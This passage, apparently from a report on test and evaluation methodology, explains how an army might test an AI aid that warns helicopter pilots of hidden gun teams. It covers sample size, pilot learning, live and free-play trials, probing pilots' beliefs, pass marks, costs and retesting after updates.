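| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 |

Doubling the number of pilots doubles the effective sample, while doubling the number of failures per pilot adds little. With 12 pilots, the effective sample can't exceed 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40, however many failures they meet. Twenty-four pilots who meet one failure each provide almost as much information about the average as 12 pilots who meet five each.

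Helmer and colleagues report that nobody yet has a validated way to model people's part in these systems, so simulated pilots are not yet an easy solution to the shortage.

### Learning from earlier failures

Pilots who have just seen the aid miss a gun team will watch the trees more carefully. Six of the 12 pilots notice the first failure they meet, seven notice the second, nine notice the third, and ten notice each of the last two. Each pilot meets the five failures in a different order, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to the later failures being easier to spot. The pilots without the aid do about as well on their first mission as on their last.

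In service, a pilot may fly for weeks before passing a gun team that the aid has missed. The first result, six out of 12, is therefore closer to what the army can expect than the average of 70%. It is also much less precise, because it is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. The team should report both figures. It can reduce how much pilots learn from the failures by spacing them out among ordinary missions, but it can't remove that learning without using a new pilot for each failure.

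The questions may have had a similar effect. Pilots who answered them before the main missions notice 23 of 30 failures, and those who answered them afterwards notice 19 of 30. The difference is 13 percentage points, but with six pilots in each group, the true effect of answering first could be anything from a drop of about 20 points to a gain of nearly 50. So the team can't tell whether the questions taught the pilots anything.

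### Live flights

Some of the test has to take place in real helicopters, because a simulator may leave out glare, vibration or fatigue. The army can't fire at its own pilots, so in these flights soldiers point replica weapons at the helicopters. Surprising pilots close to the treetops could cause a crash, so the helicopters stay at least 60 metres above the trees and a safety pilot can take control at any time.

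The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, and directs test organisations to combine live and simulated systems so that they can explore failures safely. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its safety rules for tests of AI, but its reason, that a failure puts fewer lives at risk when a vehicle has no crew, doesn't apply to an aid for pilots.

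Safety limits can also distort the results. At the 60-metre limit, pilots see more of the ground and have more time to react than at 15 metres, where they might fly in war, so they may notice more failures in the live flights. To check, the team has pilots repeat some of the simulated missions with the 60-metre limit. If they notice 85% of failures at 60 metres and 65% at 15 metres, a good live result will be weak evidence that they would notice failures when flying low.

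The live flights are also a check on the simulator. If the aid detects 40% of gun teams in a real forest but 65% in the simulated one, the simulated tree cover is probably too thin, and pilots may also find the gun teams too easy to see.

### Free play

In the last part of the test, the pilots fly in real pairs against a platoon that is trying to beat them. The platoon can hide wherever it likes, and the crews can choose their own routes. After each mission, both sides learn who saw whom.

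In the first three missions, the platoon spreads its guns across farmland and forest. By the fourth, it has learned that the aid rarely detects guns in forest and has moved them all there. The crews lose several simulated helicopters before they begin to avoid forest in the seventh mission. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure how fast an enemy can learn to exploit an AI and how fast the force can respond. In this test, the platoon takes three missions to learn and the crews take another three to respond. The share of gun teams in forest also depends on what the enemy knows, so an average of the aid's performance based on today's mix of terrain could soon be too optimistic.

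Free play also reveals problems that nobody thought to test. Two crews turn off the warning tone because it drowns out the radio, then miss marks on the map. Helmer and colleagues observe that operators "consistently surprise designers" by how they use equipment, or by not using it.

Free play is a poor way to measure rates because every mission is different and any one loss may have several causes. Porter and colleagues say the same of the large joint exercise they propose for AI-enabled systems, in which testers would observe what happens instead of planning each trial. They suggest using the exercise to look for odd behaviour and then investigating that behaviour in more controlled tests. The helicopter team does this by adding simulator missions with the tone turned off.

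To reconstruct a free-play mission, the team needs to know what the aid's cameras captured and what the pilot's map showed at each moment. An observer's note such as "over trees, no warning" leaves out most of what might have affected the AI. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build recording equipment into such systems from the start, with a secure way to collect the data.

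### Finding out what the pilots believed

The team now compares each pilot's answers with that pilot's actions and results. The table shows four of the 12 pilots in one of the missions where the aid missed a gun team.

| Pilot | Estimate of detection rate in forest (true rate 40%) | Knew in freezes what ground lay ahead | Action | Result | Explanation in interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Usually | Turned away | Undamaged | "It can't see much under trees" |
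| B | 90% | Usually | Turned away | Undamaged | "I never fly near a tree line" |
| C | 40% | Rarely | Flew on | Shot down | "I was on the radio" |
| D | 95% | Usually | Flew on | Undamaged | "The map was clear" |

A, B and D did well judged by results alone, but D survived only because the simulated gunners fired late. If the team looked only at actions, it would treat A and B as equally well informed, but B does not know that the aid performs badly over forest. C knows as much about the aid as A does, so more training on the aid's limits would not have helped C.

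Behaviour on its own can't reveal a pilot's beliefs, because it also depends on habits, orders, workload and goals. A pilot who turns away from the trees may distrust the aid, have seen the guns or dislike tree lines. A pilot who flies on may have noticed nothing, or may have seen the guns and judged them out of range. The team can separate some of these explanations by designing missions in which they would lead to different actions. For example, it could put guns on a hill in unbroken forest, where there is no tree line to avoid. If B flies straight towards the hill while A looks for another route, habit probably explains B's earlier turn.

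The team can't design a mission for every possible explanation, so it also needs to interview pilots about each flight before they learn where the guns were. The interviews may also change the main result, because the agreed definition counts any turn away from a gun team as noticing it. If pilots say that six of the 42 turns had nothing to do with the guns, the rate falls from 70% to 60%.

Interviews can mislead too, because people often make up sensible reasons for what they did by instinct. B's explanation is more convincing because it fits the 90% estimate B gave before flying. Surveys take only a few minutes and give figures that the team can compare across all 12 pilots and every mission. C's workload ratings, for instance, are much higher on the missions where C misses a failure. But a survey can't reveal a belief that its questions don't cover, so D's answers would show high trust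 in the aid but not the misunderstanding behind it.

When the methods agree, the army can choose a remedy with some confidence. B and D need a better explanation of what an empty map means, and possibly a map that turns grey where the aid can't detect threats well. C needs less radio work, or an alert when the helicopter approaches forest.

### Setting a pass mark

The team should set the pass mark before the pilots with the aid begin their missions, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Helmer and colleagues expect the standards militaries adopt for such tests to depend on which internal interest group wins, which is another reason to write down the mark and the reasoning behind it early.

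Scoring the aid alone would not be enough. Helmer and colleagues point out that an AI that is right 95% of the time may do worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time, if people find its errors harder to correct. For example, pilots who notice 20% of the more accurate aid's errors would be aware of 96% of gun teams, while pilots who notice 70% of the less accurate aid's errors would be aware of 97%.

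A reasonable minimum is that pilots with the aid should do no worse over forest than pilots without it, who spotted 80% of gun teams. The aid detects 40%. If pilots notice a share x of the rest, the total is

0.4 + 0.6x,

which reaches 0.8 when x is about 67%. So the pass mark is 67%. This assumes that pilots act on every correct warning. If they dismiss some, the mark has to be higher.

The pilots noticed 70% of the failures, just above the 67% mark. But if the true rate were exactly 67%, about half of all such tests would give a result above it by luck. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be above 67%, so the pilots would have to notice at least 51 of the 60 failures. Many good aids would fail that test because 12 pilots are too few.

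One solution is to allow three outcomes. The aid passes if pilots notice 51 or more failures. It fails if they notice 29 or fewer, because the whole interval is then below 67%. In between, the army either tests more pilots or fields the aid with restrictions. The middle range is uncomfortably wide, but a single cut-off would only hide the uncertainty.

With 42, the aid falls in the middle range, but two other findings count against it. The pilots noticed only half of the first failures they met. That rate would give a total of 70%, which is worse than flying without the aid. A likely reason is that an empty map reassures pilots, so they look out of the window less. The interviews also suggest that some of the 42 were lucky turns. It would be sensible to allow the aid over farmland, where it detects 94% of gun teams, and have crews plan and fly forest routes as if it were switched off. The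 team should give the squadrons the figures as well as the rule. Helmer and colleagues stress that users and decision-makers need test results to judge the risks they are taking.

The army can also set a standard for individual pilots, using one question and no statistics. Any pilot who thinks an empty map means there are no guns should have more training before flying with the aid, however well the group does.

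### What the test costs

The 12 pilots with the aid each fly 13 simulated missions of 45 minutes, and the 12 without it each fly five. That takes 162 hours, or about 20 working days on one simulator, not counting the extra missions on height and the warning tone. The team also needs several weeks for the task analysis, the recorded clips, the interviews and the scoring. The live flights require helicopters, fuel and a platoon of soldiers.

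Later programmes could avoid some of these costs. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. For example, one helicopter programme could reuse a simulated forest that an earlier one had checked against real flights.

A programme that can't run the full test could have 24 pilots take the prediction test and then each face one unannounced failure of the aid, during simulator sessions their squadrons have already scheduled. This would need few extra simulator hours, and no pilot could have learned from an earlier failure. The team would lose the freezes, the free play and most of its ability to explain why a particular pilot did badly. But it would still learn roughly how often pilots notice the aid's first mistake, which is the test's most important figure.

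### After an update

Kane and Chaudhry contrast generative AI, which changes constantly, with older military AI that does one task and stays fixed. The helicopter aid also does one task, but it will change, because the army will want the developers to retrain it on forest terrain.

Suppose the new version detects 75% of gun teams in forest, up from 40%, but only 55% in reed beds, down from 90%. Pilots who know the old version predict how well the new one will perform on the recorded clips where the two versions give different results. If they still expect it to work well over reeds, the squadrons need a briefing before the update goes into their helicopters. Each pilot then sees the new version fail once over reeds in the next scheduled simulator session. The team should also test some newly trained pilots, because they may make different mistakes.

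The aid may need testing again even without an update. The manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. For this aid, the triggers might include a move to a region with different trees, a new type of enemy weapon, or a rise in the number of gun teams that crews report but the aid missed. Helmer and colleagues say testing may have to happen quickly and in the theatre of war. A squadron that has just arrived in a new country could set out a few soldiers with replica weapons, ask its pilots to predict how many the aid will detect, and then fly past to find out.

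Porter and colleagues propose dividing such work into frequent simple checks by each unit, less frequent and more detailed checks by an expert at battalion level, and formal tests of each major upgrade. Their proposal is for systems that keep learning in service, which they advise the Pentagon not to pursue for now, but the same division would suit an aid that changes only a few times a year.

It is uncertain how regularly the services would do any of this. GAO's 13 recommendations on weapon testing included repeated rounds of tests aided by digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the recommendations and partly with five.

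If an update goes badly, the army may want to restore the old version, and under the manual, test organisations should support this option. But pilots who have learned to trust the aid over forest would then have one that misses most of the guns there. Helicopters in the same squadron may also have different versions for a few weeks. Porter and colleagues recommend releasing updates in batches so that individual machines don't develop their own strengths and weaknesses. Until the whole squadron has the same version, pilots need to check which one they have before each flight, and the team can ask them which it is during a freeze, along with its other questions.
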